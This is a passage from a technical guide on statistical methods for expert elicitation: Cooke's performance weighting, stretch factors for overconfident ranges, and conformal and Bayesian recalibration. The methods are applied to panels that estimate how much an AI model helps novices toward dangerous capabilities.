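An expert could get a decent statistical accuracy by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke also scores how much the answers narrow things down. For each question, the analyst takes the span from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, includes the true answer if it is known, and adds 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this span that the expert's four bins cover, the information score is

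I = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

averaged over the questions. It is zero for someone who spreads probability evenly over the whole span. For ratios such as uplift, it makes sense to measure the shares on a logarithmic scale.

On a scale from 0 to 100%, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14. Halving the range roughly doubles the score in this example. The score also depends on how the expert spreads probability within the range. Hanea and Nane show that percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, despite the much wider range, because the expert has put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

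The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that the statistical accuracy C reaches a cut-off, α:

weight ∝ C × I if C ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

Suppose A's information score is 0.55 and B's is 1.14. Multiplying these by their statistical accuracy scores gives 0.46 for A and 0.016 for B, so without a cut-off A gets 97% of the weight and B gets 3%. B's answers are twice as informative, but this barely helps B, because information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while statistical accuracy scores usually differ by several orders of magnitude. Cooke intended this, so that experts couldn't make up for being wrong by being precise.

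The analyst then averages the experts' probabilities, using these weights. If A sees a 10% chance that a model's uplift is above 5 and B sees a 1% chance, the combined probability is 9.7%. With equal weights it would be 5.5%. (Averaging the experts' percentiles instead of their probabilities gives a different result, usually a narrower one, as a later section explains.)

The analyst can fix the cut-off at 0.05 or 0.01, set it so low that every expert counts, or try every possible value and keep the one whose combined distribution scores best on the test questions. The last option typically gives weight to only one or two experts. Cooke also considered searching directly for the best-scoring set of weights, but rejected it because a worse expert could then get more weight than a better one, and experts might try to game the result. With a cut-off, experts who answer many questions maximize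 their expected weight by stating what they really believe.

### The record of professional panels

Few professional experts score well. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, analysed 33 panels commissioned between 2006 and 2015 on subjects ranging from invasive fish to airport safety. Only 87 of the 320 experts scored above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001.

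These scores imply a rough upper limit on the experts' hit rates. On ten questions, the most common number in these panels, an expert generally has to miss at least five to score below 0.005 and at least six to score below 0.0001. The typical panel member's 90% ranges therefore probably contained the true value about half the time or less, much as in laboratory studies of students and professionals. The comparison is harder for panels with more test questions, because missing a smaller share of them is enough for a very low score.

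Newer panels have produced similar results. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports that the collection had grown to 49 panels by 2019, and that 133 of 516 experts scored above 0.05. Hemming and colleagues found a higher share, 23 of 58, among people who predicted the results of future monitoring on the Great Barrier Reef. Those participants had used the four-step format and discussed their first answers as a group. Either could have raised their scores, but the questions may also have been easier. The study also shows that an analyst can score four-step answers with Cooke's method by rescaling the ranges to 90% and treating the best guess as the 50th percentile.

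Within a panel, the best expert's statistical accuracy is usually at least 10,000 times the worst expert's. With so few questions, some of that difference must be luck. Cooke and colleagues tested whether all of it could be luck. For each of the 49 panels, they created 1,000 scrambled panels by shuffling the answers to each question among the experts, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real people's answers. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panels should look like the scrambled ones. In 42 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average statistical accuracy was above the median for the scrambled panels. In 20 it was above the 95th percentile, whereas chance alone would produce two or three such panels.

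Some experts are therefore consistently better than others, at least across the questions in one session. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone could still explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of panels.

Some questions also mislead nearly everyone. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes a panel on how fast airborne particles settle on surfaces. When the researchers weighted the experts equally, 13 of the 14 true values were above the combined 50th percentile, and the combination's statistical accuracy was 0.001. Performance weighting raised it to 0.52 by giving all the weight to one expert, which helped only because that expert did not share the common error.

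### Does performance weighting work on new questions?

Weights fitted to the test questions will do well on those questions, so researchers need to check them on others. Because the true answers to target questions rarely become known, they split the test questions, calculate the weights from one part and see how well the combined distribution does on the rest.

For each of the 33 panels, Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, calculated weights from 80% of the test questions and scored the weighted combination on the remaining 20%. They repeated this for every possible split, of which there are 45 for a panel with ten questions. Performance weighting had a higher average product of statistical accuracy and information than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. In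 the 2019 collection, it scored higher in 42 of 49.

Performance weighting's advantage came from narrower distributions. It roughly doubled the information score, but on the questions left out, its statistical accuracy averaged 0.43 in the 2019 collection, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Neither figure is bad, and two or three questions are too few to show much of a difference. Still, the result matters to a developer who fears that a range is too narrow, because performance weighting made it narrower without making it more accurate in this sense. The extra information is worth having if it saves the developer from needless safeguards, but it is worth much less if the main worry is missing a dangerous model.

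Earlier work by other researchers had produced less favourable results. Robert Clemen left out one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 panels, which is not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng applied the same approach to 28 panels and found a significant advantage, but it was no longer significant when they extended the analysis to 40.

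Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, and illustrated this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and their combined probability is 50%. If one tail is left out, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined probability of tails falls to 32%. The analyst then uses that lower probability to predict the missing tail. Leaving out a head causes the opposite error. In general, leaving out a question gives more weight to the experts who did worst on it.

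This reply seems right. The same bias should also affect the 80% splits, though less, which makes the 26 wins more impressive. Colson and Cooke also report large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the method's standard software, so part of the disagreement may come from differences in code.

Another objection is that the validation uses the method's own scores to judge it. Clemen suggested instead measuring how close the combined 50th percentile was to the true value. Eggstaff and colleagues did this for an earlier set of panels, and performance weighting was closer in 74% of 75 million predictions. Because those predictions overlap heavily, the number of panels (62) is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of predictions. The result still suggests that experts who score better also know more, and are not just better at describing their uncertainty.

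The validation supports performance weighting as a general practice, but it cannot show that the weights in any one panel are reliable. In a 2018 panel on ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 test questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one split of the questions. For seven of them, the weight ranged from none to all of the total depending on which questions the researchers left out. Hemming and colleagues likewise found that performance weights can improve a panel's answers but are not guaranteed to. In a panel on surgical procedures, equal weighting did better than performance weighting however the researchers divided the questions.

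### Why Cooke leaves the ranges alone

Cooke never widens an expert's ranges, even when test questions show that they are too narrow. Colson and Cooke avoid the word "calibration" because it gives engineers the impression that analysts adjust experts the way they adjust instruments.

The reasons follow from Cooke and Goossens' view that expert judgement should be treated as scientific data, which others can check and the analyst should not try to improve. An expert's percentiles are a hypothesis about where the true answers will fall. The analyst uses the test questions to measure how well the evidence supports that hypothesis, and relies on it more when the support is stronger. If the analyst widens a range, it is no longer the expert's hypothesis, and the expert might not defend it.

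Evaluators also need an incentive to be honest because, unlike instruments, they might react to being corrected. If they learn that the developer will double the width of every range, they can halve their ranges in advance, and the correction will achieve nothing. Under performance weighting, halving their ranges would lower their scores.

These are good reasons to prefer a well-scoring expert's own range to a badly scoring expert's widened one, but they are less persuasive when no expert scores well. The concern about honesty is also weaker if the analyst works out the correction after the experts have answered, without having told them to expect it, though that can only work once with the same people.

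### When every expert scores badly

About a fifth of the 33 panels had no expert with a score above 0.05. If each expert has a 26% chance of an acceptable score, as in the 2019 collection, a panel of three has about a 40% chance of having no expert with one, and a panel of nine has about a 7% chance. Experts in the same field tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance of having none is higher for larger panels than this calculation gives. Anthropic had three chemists on its panel for Claude Mythos 5.1.

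Performance weights are relative, so they are dangerous when every expert scores poorly. If the best expert scores 0.0001 and the next best 0.0000001, the best one gets almost all the weight despite performing very badly. Hanea and Nane advise using equal weights when all the scores are this low.

Equal weights help if the experts are wrong in different ways. If one evaluator's range is 1 to 2 and another's is 4 to 8, the average covers both and may contain a true value of 3 that both missed. This happens often. Hanea and Nane found that only 6.7% of 222 combined distributions from 74 panels scored below 0.05 on the test questions, a far smaller share than among individual experts.

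But if four evaluators all give a range of 1.5 to 2.5, any average of their answers will be much the same, whatever the weights. Cooke and Goossens report a panel of four experts on how radioactive material moves through soil. After 31 test questions, every expert and every combination scored around 0.0001. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation and attributed the result to the small panel and bad luck. A shared misunderstanding of soils seems more likely than bad luck with the answers, since experts with accurate percentiles would score that low about once in 10,000 attempts. In a Spanish panel on antibiotic resistance, performance weighting raised the combination's statistical accuracy from 0.00001 to 0.00004, which is still too low to be useful.

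A developer with such a panel knows that it should not rely on the ranges as they stand, but Cooke's method doesn't provide replacements. The developer can look for other experts, but few people may both know how to make a nerve agent and be available to evaluate an AI model. Otherwise, it has to widen the ranges.

### What makes a good test question

General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, are unsuitable for testing experts. Experts are no better than other people at stating their uncertainty about the answers, and their scores on such questions don't predict their scores in their own field. According to Hanea and Nane, the best test questions are predictions about the subject itself, such as figures that an agency will publish next month. Unpublished past results on the subject and predictions about a neighbouring subject are reasonable alternatives, and past results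 from a neighbouring subject are a last resort.

The questions should call for the same kind of reasoning as the target questions, not for memory. In an early study of space debris, the researchers asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in particular years. The experts didn't know the yearly figures, so they assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens count this as a failure because the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply.

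A study of invasive species in the Great Lakes is a better model for AI evaluations, because its experts also had to make estimates about a world that nobody could observe. They estimated how much fishing there would have been if ships had never brought in foreign species. The researchers tested them on catches, spending and similar figures for 2006 that government agencies had not yet released. The nine experts' scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. The test covered only the real world, however, and an expert who predicted catches well could still be bad at estimating what the lakes would be like without the foreign species.

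### Test questions for AI evaluators

Questions about the results of unpublished uplift trials come closest to what a developer wants to know. These trials measure how people perform both with and without the model, so evaluators can be tested on the uplift ratio itself, which the Great Lakes study could not do for its imaginary lakes. The Forecasting Research Institute could already score its 77 forecasters this way on the 12 questions about Active Site's laboratory trial. But all 12 questions concern the same volunteers and the same models, so one mistaken belief about novices could make most of a forecaster's answers wrong. Two or three questions about each of several trials would be a better test.

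Trial results are also noisy. If 10% of novices would succeed in the long run, a group of 77 will usually contain between 4 and 12 successes, or about 5% to 16%. Even an evaluator who knew the true rate would need a range that wide to be right nine times in ten. The analyst should therefore ask evaluators to estimate the trial's result, tell them the number of participants and remind them to allow for chance. Nobody runs trials with real weapons, so the test still can't show whether evaluators know how harmless laboratory work compares with the dangerous kind. Toxicologists have the same problem when they estimate a lethal dose for humans from animal experiments, and Cooke and Goossens regard that as a proper use of expert judgement.

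Benchmark results are much easier to get. Companies release new models every few weeks, with dozens of scores, so an analyst could collect 20 answers within a month or two. The scores are precise, and evaluators can't know them in advance unless they work for the company. However, most benchmarks measure what a model does alone, whereas uplift depends on what a person manages to do with it. Forecasters have tended to underestimate benchmark scores but overestimate novices' success in the laboratory, so an evaluator who gives good ranges for one may not do so for the other. A developer that weighted its panel by benchmark predictions might give most of the weight to people who follow AI news and very little to its virologists. Benchmark questions are best for checking whether an evaluator's 90% ranges are far too narrow, and should count for less in deciding whose view of uplift to trust.

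Task completion rates fall in between. Teaching laboratories know how many students grow a cell culture successfully at the first attempt, and security firms know how often their testers break into a client's network within a week. Much of this data is unpublished, and an analyst could gather it without running a trial. Questions about these rates test what evaluators know about how hard each step is without AI, which any estimate of danger needs, but not what they know about how much the model helps. Weighting evaluators by their answers to these questions alone would have given less weight to the virologists who forecast Active Site's trial, although they were the most realistic group about uplift.

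All three kinds of question concern how much a model helps. A dangerous threshold also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how they would respond to a new tool, and success in predicting laboratory results is no evidence of insight into terrorists. For cybercrime, an analyst could ask experts to predict next quarter's count of ransomware incidents, which at least depends on what real attackers do. Biological attacks are too rare to provide a comparable question. Colson and Cooke cite a warning that there may be no expertise in predicting outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour. The developer would do better to keep estimates about attackers separate from the panel's estimates of uplift, so that good scores on uplift questions do not make the estimates about attackers seem more reliable.

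## Calculating how far to stretch a range

Evaluators often attach different levels of confidence to their ranges, and most people's ranges contain the true value less often than their stated confidence implies. An analyst who wants 90% ranges from a panel may therefore have to adjust them twice. The first adjustment converts every range to 90% stated confidence, assuming that the evaluators' stated confidence is accurate. The second corrects for overconfidence and requires evidence of how often such ranges contain the true value.

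### Converting ranges to the same stated confidence

In the four-step format, one evaluator may be 60% sure of a range and another 85% sure. The IDEA protocol, a two-round procedure like SaferAI's, has a simple rule for making such ranges comparable. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, applied it to 76 people's predictions about the Great Barrier Reef. The rule changes each arm of the range, meaning the distance from the best guess to one end:

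new arm = old arm × target confidence / stated confidence

To convert a 60% range to 90%, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 1.5. For ratios, the analyst measures these distances on a logarithmic scale, so a range of 1.2 to 3.0 around a best guess of 1.9 becomes about 0.95 to 3.8.

This linear rule assumes that equal increases in width add equal amounts of probability. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues chose it for simplicity. They only needed to show everyone's ranges on one chart before the group discussion, and more elaborate methods made little difference to the chart. Participants saw their converted ranges and could change them in the second round. If a developer converts the ranges after the evaluators have finished, the evaluators don't get that chance to correct them.

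The linear rule works badly at the extremes of stated confidence. Hanea and Hemming's *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol* lists very low confidence among the rule's difficulties. If an expert is only 10% sure of a range, the rule stretches it ninefold. SaferAI avoids this by accepting only answers from 50% to 100%, but an answer of 100% is also a problem. The linear rule would make that range a tenth narrower, and the bell-curve formula below would shrink it to a single point. When an evaluator claims 100% confidence, it is better to ask them for a narrower range that they would expect to be wrong one time in ten.

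### From a hit rate to a stretch factor

Suppose an evaluator's 90% ranges contain the true value only a fraction h of the time. The stretch factor k needed to raise h to 90% depends on how the errors are distributed, especially how often the true value falls far outside the range.

If errors follow a bell curve around the best guess, an arm contains a share h of them when its length is z standard deviations, where z depends only on h. It is 0.674 for 50% and 1.645 for 90%. The standard deviation cancels out, which leaves

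k = 1.645 / z(h)

The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, so very large errors are more common than under a bell curve. The share of errors outside the range falls by the same proportion with each extra arm's length:

k = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − h)

For example, if the hit rate is 50%, half the errors fall beyond one arm length, a quarter beyond two and an eighth beyond three. For only a tenth to fall outside the range, each arm has to be 3.32 times its original length.

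An analyst could also treat the hit rate as the stated confidence and use the linear rule, which gives k = 0.9/h. The table compares the results and shows in brackets the stretched upper end for the running example, whose original range is 1.2 to 3.0.

| Hit rate of 90% ranges | Linear rule | Bell curve | Exponential tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.80 (4.3) | 2.44 (5.8) | 3.32 (8.7) |
| 60% | 1.50 (3.8) | 1.95 (4.6) | 2.51 (6.0) |
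| 70% | 1.29 (3.4) | 1.59 (3.9) | 1.91 (4.6) |
| 80% | 1.13 (3.2) | 1.28 (3.4) | 1.43 (3.7) |

The methods nearly agree at a hit rate of 80%, where the range needs little stretching. They diverge at lower hit rates because the analyst has to guess more about errors outside the range. The linear rule assumes that errors are as dense outside the range as inside it. At a hit rate of 50%, this implies that doubling a range would make it certain to contain the true value, which is hard to believe of any expert.

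The best evidence favours error distributions with heavy tails. In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, Shlyakhter (1994) compared old measurements in nuclear and particle physics with later, much more precise ones. Exponential tails fitted the errors well, while a bell curve fitted them very poorly even after he widened it. Bailey's larger collection of scientific measurements also contained far too many extreme errors for a bell curve. Nobody has enough data to know how evaluators' errors about uplift are distributed, so it is prudent to treat the bell-curve factor as a low estimate and calculate the exponential factor as well.

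With k = 2, the running example's range becomes 0.76 to 4.7. The upper end is just below the threshold of 5, which it would reach at k of about 2.1. A k of 2 is the right correction for a hit rate of about 59% if errors follow a bell curve, or 68% if they have exponential tails. At a hit rate of 50%, the corrected upper end is above 5 under either assumption.

When a panel uses the four-step format, the analyst should measure the hit rate after converting the ranges. In the study by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, the experts' ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time after the researchers rescaled them to 80% confidence. Widening those rescaled ranges to contain the true value 90% of the time takes a factor of 1.65 assuming a bell curve, or 2.0 assuming exponential tails. These factors don't apply to the experts' original ranges, which had different widths.

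The stretch factor is also very uncertain when the hit rate comes from only a few questions. Five hits out of ten are compatible with a true hit rate from 19% to 81%, so the bell-curve factor could be from about 1.25 to 7. With 25 hits out of 50, it could still be from about 1.8 to 3.6.

### Stretching the range that comes naturally

People who know that their ranges are usually too narrow may widen them before answering, and an analyst who then applies a stretch factor corrects for the same error twice. In December 2025 the statistician Andrew Gelman proposed that people making their own estimates avoid this by first writing down a guess and reasonable-looking bounds, without aiming for any particular confidence level, and then widening the range by a fixed factor.

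Gelman took the factor from Alpert and Raiffa's early experiments, in which only about a third of people's 50% ranges contained the answer. Under a bell curve, raising that share from 33% to 50% means widening the ranges by a factor of 0.67/0.43, or 1.56, which he rounded to 1.5. To get a 95% range, he multiplied the widened 50% range by 3. He used a logarithmic scale for positive quantities, and tried the method on the number of yards the American football player Tom Brady had thrown in his career. His first bounds of 20,000 and 100,000 became 13,000 and 150,000. The answer was 89,214, which the original range already contained, but we can't learn much about a 50% range from one example.

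The same reasoning gives a factor of about 3.8 for a 90% range, which would stretch the running example to between 0.33 and 10.9. That is far too much if the evaluators really tried to be 90% sure. But some people give ranges of about the same width whatever confidence they are asked for, and for them it might be right. An analyst could check for this by asking evaluators for both a 50% and a 90% range on a few questions and seeing whether the two are nearly the same width.

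### Measuring the factor with test questions

An analyst with enough test questions can measure k without assuming a distribution of errors. The method comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique for putting reliable ranges around the outputs of machine-learning models. For each test question, the analyst calculates a scaled error by dividing the distance between the best guess and the true answer by the length of the arm on that side. A scaled error of 1 or less means the range contained the true answer, and a scaled error of 2 means the arm would have had to be twice as long to reach it. For ratios, the analyst measures both distances on a logarithmic scale. If an evaluator's best guess is an uplift of 2, the upper end is 4 and the trial finds 6, the scaled error is ln(6/2)/ln(4/2), or 1.58.

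The analyst then sorts the scaled errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at this position as k:

position = 0.9 × (number of test questions + 1), rounded up

The rule works because, if the new question is of the same kind as the test questions, its scaled error is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking. With nine test questions there are ten places, so the new error has a 90% chance of not being the largest. Nine is the minimum for a 90% range because, with fewer questions, even a range stretched to match the largest test error would have less than a 90% chance of containing the answer.

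A factor calculated from so few questions is unreliable. With 9 to 18 questions, k is the largest scaled error, so one badly worded question can determine it. The 90% is also an average over many possible sets of test questions. With 9 questions, the stretched ranges have about a 13% chance of containing fewer than 80% of future answers. With 19, k is the second-largest scaled error and that chance falls to about 8%.

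*Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) provides real data for trying the rule. It lists one expert's 90% ranges for the number of radar-tracked objects that entered orbit in each of 26 years. Only eight of the ranges contained the true number, a hit rate of 31%. For 26 questions, the rule takes the 25th scaled error, which is 6.0. In that year the expert's best guess was 252.5 and the upper end of the range was 347.5, but 823 objects entered orbit. The formulas above give a factor of 4.2 with a bell curve and 6.3 with exponential tails, so the measured factor is much closer to the result with exponential tails.

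### A Bayesian model for the same data

The conformal rule multiplies both arms by the same factor and leaves the best guess unchanged. Clemen and Lichtendahl instead estimate three multipliers for each expert, one each for the best guess, the lower arm and the upper arm. They start with vague assumptions about these multipliers, then give more weight to the combinations that make the true answers more probable.

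For the expert above, the middle estimates were 0.41 for the best guess, 2.07 for the lower arm and 7.73 for the upper arm. The best guesses were therefore about two and a half times too high, and after correcting for that, the upper arms should have been almost eight times as long. For the following year, the expert had given a range of 572 to 865, with a best guess of 712. The model changed this to a range of 2 to 1,490, with a best guess of 335. The conformal rule gives a similar range, 0 to about 1,630, but keeps the expert's best guess of 712.

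A correction this large may be due more to the questions than to the expert. The expert was answering the space-debris questions that Cooke and Goossens counted as a failure. An evaluator could do as badly on questions about which nobody has useful knowledge, and a factor of 6 from those questions would be no guide to how far to stretch uplift estimates.

The Bayesian approach is more useful when there are several experts and few test questions each. Clemen and Lichtendahl fitted a second version of the model to all seven experts in the study, assuming that experts in one field tend to make similar errors. One expert's answers can then help correct another's ranges, even if the second expert has never answered a test question. For a new expert like this, the middle estimates were 1.83 for the lower arm and 5.07 for the upper. The model changed an answer of 400, 450 and 500 to 38, 417 and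 1,202. A developer that adds a chemist to its panel at the last minute could use the same approach.

Experts on the same panel can still need very different factors. *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement* (Hartley and French, 2020) estimated factors for four experts on children's health insurance in Arkansas, whose 90% ranges had contained 42% of the answers. The middle estimates ran from 1.3 to 3.6 for the lower arms of their ranges and from 2.0 to 11.4 for the upper arms. One expert's ranges had missed 30% of the answers and another's 80%, so a single factor for the panel would have been too small for some experts and too large for others.

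All these methods need test questions that are reasonably independent. To allow for questions whose answers share a common cause, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) calculates an effective number of questions, which is smaller than the number asked. A standard formula for equally correlated observations shows how large the loss can be:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

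Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as 3 independent questions, and a thousand would provide only slightly more. A dozen questions about the same uplift trial may be equivalent to only a few independent tests.

### Borrowing a factor from past errors

Most developers don't yet have a test record for their evaluators. Shlyakhter, a physicist at Harvard, suggested using default safety factors from other fields until better data are available. To calculate these factors, an analyst compares old estimates that had stated uncertainties with later, better values and works out how often errors of each size occurred. The analyst then widens current ranges by as much as the old ones would have needed.

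To summarise the old errors, Shlyakhter assumed that the true uncertainty is always at least as large as the stated one, but larger by an amount that varies from case to case. A number u describes how much it varies. At u = 0 the stated uncertainties are right and errors follow a bell curve, while from about 1 upwards the tails are close to exponential. For large errors, the share that differ from the estimate by more than x stated standard deviations is then about

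e^(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

A u of about 1 fitted the physical measurements, and a u of about 3 fitted the forecasts of population and energy use. With the share set to 10%, x is 3.0 for the measurements and 6.2 for the forecasts. A correct 90% range would need an x of only 1.645, so the stretch factors are about 1.8 and 3.8. In the running example, the upper end would be 4.4 with the first factor and 10.7 with the second. The threshold of 5 lies between them, so the decision depends on whether the analyst thinks the measurements or the forecasts are the better comparison. The forecasts seem closer because uplift depends on people's behaviour and on a fast-changing technology, though neither set of experts was estimating anything like uplift.

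Even the larger factor may be too small for forecasts. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) examined 544 US government forecasts of 1990 energy production and use. It left out 144 of them, about a quarter, because their errors were more than 100 times the stated uncertainty. Shlyakhter reasoned that uncertainty about the forecasting model's inputs could not explain such errors. He may be right, but people who rely on a forecast are misled just as badly when the model itself is wrong.

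The choice matters most for rare, extreme outcomes. In the same work, Shlyakhter started with a sea-level projection that assumed a bell curve and put the probability of a rise of more than 1.5 metres by 2050 at about five in a million. The mildest of his corrections, u = 1, raised that probability to 1.8% without changing the central estimate.

He also advised analysts to disclose the safety factor and to apply it only after making the ordinary estimate, so that others can undo it. A developer following this advice would publish both the evaluators' original range and the stretched one. Outsiders who thought a factor of 2 was too small could then apply a larger one.

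### Natural limits and lopsided ranges

A stretched range can include impossible values. If an evaluator estimates that 6% of novices succeed at a step, with a range of 2% to 20%, doubling the distance from the estimate to each end gives −2% to 34%. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues cut such ranges off at the limit, which is 0% here. Hartley and French also redistribute the probability that lay beyond the limit, so that the total is still 100%.

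It is usually better to stretch percentages on the log-odds scale, which has no limits. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Doubling the arms of the evaluator's range on this scale gives 0.6% to 49%. The upper end is much higher than doubling in percentage points would give, because the same distance in log-odds spans more percentage points near 50% than near 0%.

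Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so they don't work if the evaluator's range ends exactly at either value. According to Hanea and Hemming, experts often give the physical limits as the ends of their ranges. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues suggest replacing zeros with very small numbers, such as 0.00001 for the low end and 0.0001 for the best guess, so that analysts can apply Cooke's scores. This is risky when stretching a range on a logarithmic scale, because the length of the arm then depends mainly on how many zeros the analyst types. The analyst should instead ask whether the evaluator means "impossible" or "less than one in a thousand".

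Uplift ratios also have an upper limit. If a quarter of people succeed without the model, uplift cannot exceed 4, so an upper end of 4.7 would be impossible and uplift could not reach a threshold of 5.

When the best guess is not in the middle, stretching makes the range more lopsided. Suppose the panel in the running example had given 1.5 as its best guess. At k = 2, the range would become 0.96 to 6.0, with the upper end past the threshold. With a best guess of 2.4, it would become 0.6 to 3.75. The panel that expects less uplift therefore ends up with the higher upper end, because its best guess was further from the top of the original range.

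This makes sense if the long arm reflects real doubt about high values, but evaluators may give their best guess casually. The analyst can avoid relying on that guess by extending both ends by the same factor. For a range of 1.2 to 3.0, doubling the total width this way gives 0.76 to 4.7, regardless of the best guess. If the two methods put the upper end on different sides of the threshold, the analyst should ask the evaluators to explain their best guess before calculating further.

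### When the best guess is biased

When evaluators consistently guess too high or too low, the analyst can estimate a shift before calculating the stretch. For ratios, the shift is the average, across test questions, of the logarithm of the true value divided by the best guess. The analyst then moves each best guess by that amount on the log scale and recalculates the scaled errors from the shifted guesses. A stretch factor calculated before the shift would already include the bias, so using both would correct for the bias twice.

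If true values are typically two-thirds of a panel's best guesses, the running example's range shifts down from 1.2–3.0 to 0.8–2.0. Stretching it by 2 then gives 0.5–3.2, compared with 0.76–4.7 without the shift. A downward shift can therefore make a model close to the threshold look safe, so it needs stronger evidence than a stretch does.

When most true values are below the best guesses, it can be hard to tell whether the best guesses are too high and need shifting, or the lower arms are too short and need stretching. Hartley and French argue that with only three percentiles per question, estimating a shift as well as a factor for each arm would make the results depend almost entirely on the analyst's starting assumptions. They criticise Clemen and Lichtendahl's model for this reason, and leave the best guess unchanged unless experts give five percentiles. In the Arkansas study, which had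 five percentiles per question, adding a shift changed the cumulative probabilities by at most 12 percentage points.

The bias may also depend on the true value. *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020) describes six fisheries experts who estimated a fish stock's size as a share of its size before fishing began. The experts tended to overestimate depleted stocks and underestimate healthy ones. Shifting every estimate by the same amount would have made one of these errors worse, so the researchers fitted a curve that lets the correction vary with the true share.

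Estimates of novices' success may need a curve too. The designers of Active Site's trial were nearly right about cell culture but far too optimistic about two harder tasks. Fitting a curve requires test questions across the whole range of difficulty, which few developers are likely to have. Without them, the analyst can at least limit any shift to questions about tasks similar in difficulty to those tested.

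### Keeping the range and lowering its confidence

An analyst can keep an expert's range and lower the probability attached to it instead of widening it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) did this with climate-model projections in 2013. For a future with high emissions, 90% of the spread in model results lay between 2.6 and 4.8°C of warming by the end of the century. To allow for uncertainties that the models might not capture, the panel called this range "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%. At 66%, a true 90% range would be 1.7 times as wide if errors follow a bell curve, and 2.1 times as wide if they have exponential tails.

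An analyst who knows that a panel's 90% ranges contain the true value half the time can leave a range unchanged and report it as "1.2 to 3.0, with 50% confidence". This requires no assumption about errors outside the range. It also suits analysts who share Cooke's objection to altering an expert's answer.

Lowering the confidence attached to a range is a good way to report the evidence, but it doesn't show how far outside the range the true uplift might be, which is what a developer most needs to know when deciding about a threshold. A 50% chance that the uplift lies outside 1.2 to 3.0 could mean that it is probably just above 3, or that it has a substantial chance of being above 5. To tell these apart, the developer has to make the same assumptions about the tails as when stretching the range.

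### Whether correcting probabilities is coherent

Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove that an analyst can't correct experts' judgments by applying one fixed rule to every stated probability. Suppose an analyst finds that only a third of experts' 50% ranges contain the true value and decides to read every "50%" as "33%". An expert who gives a 50% range also believes there is a 50% chance that the true value lies outside it. The correction would turn both probabilities into 33%, so they would add up to 66% instead of 100%.

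A rule that adjusts probabilities based only on their stated values can be consistent only if it leaves them unchanged. The general proof starts by dividing the possible values of a quantity into n sections that the expert considers equally likely, so that each has a probability of 1/n. The rule must give every section the same new probability, and because the new probabilities must also add up to 1, each is still 1/n. An event that covers several sections keeps its old probability too, because its probability is the sum of theirs.

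This argument does not apply to stretching a range, because stretching treats probabilities inside and outside the range differently. Moving the ends outward still leaves a distribution that adds up to 100%. Kadane and Fischhoff give ranges that are too narrow as an example of what their proof does not cover, and Hartley and French make the same point in defence of their own model. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, also correct a whole distribution at once, with a single adjustable number. However, an analyst can't turn a factor meant for ranges into a rule for every probability that an evaluator states.

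Kadane and Fischhoff also have a practical objection, which is harder to answer. How confident people seem depends on details of the question, and they are often overconfident on hard questions but underconfident on easy ones. A correction from one setting could therefore make answers in another worse. Soll and Klayman's results show how much the wording alone can matter. By the bell-curve formula, their participants' 80% ranges would have to be stretched by a factor of 2.5 to contain the answer 80% of the time when the researchers asked for a range directly, but only by 1.6 when they asked about each end separately.

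They conclude that it is better to help people give well-calibrated answers in the first place, mainly through prompt and clear feedback. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities rarely get such feedback, so correcting their ranges afterwards is often the only option. But the objection is a strong reason to measure the factor with questions of the same format and similar difficulty, and to be cautious about any factor taken from physics or energy forecasting.

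### Experts who expect their ranges to be stretched

Experts who expect their ranges to be widened may narrow them to offset the correction. The statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1971 that an analyst whose expert suspects a correction may be "on the escalator to perdition". Clemen and Lichtendahl, who quote him, admit to having no strong counterargument but believe that most experts would rather have their errors corrected.

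Test questions are a better safeguard than goodwill against evaluators who narrow their ranges to offset the stretching. If an evaluator halves every range in a session, including those for the test questions, all the scaled errors double, so the conformal rule doubles k and the final range is unchanged. This protection fails if the evaluator narrows only the ranges that affect the decision, so the analyst should mix the test questions with the others and not reveal which is which. It also fails if k comes from an earlier session or another field, because narrower ranges today don't change it.

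## Combining the ranges of several evaluators

A developer with a panel of evaluators has several ranges for the same uplift and must combine them into one. Some methods leave the width unchanged, while others widen the result nearly as much as a stretch factor would. An analyst who overlooks this can easily correct the same overconfidence twice by also applying a stretch factor.

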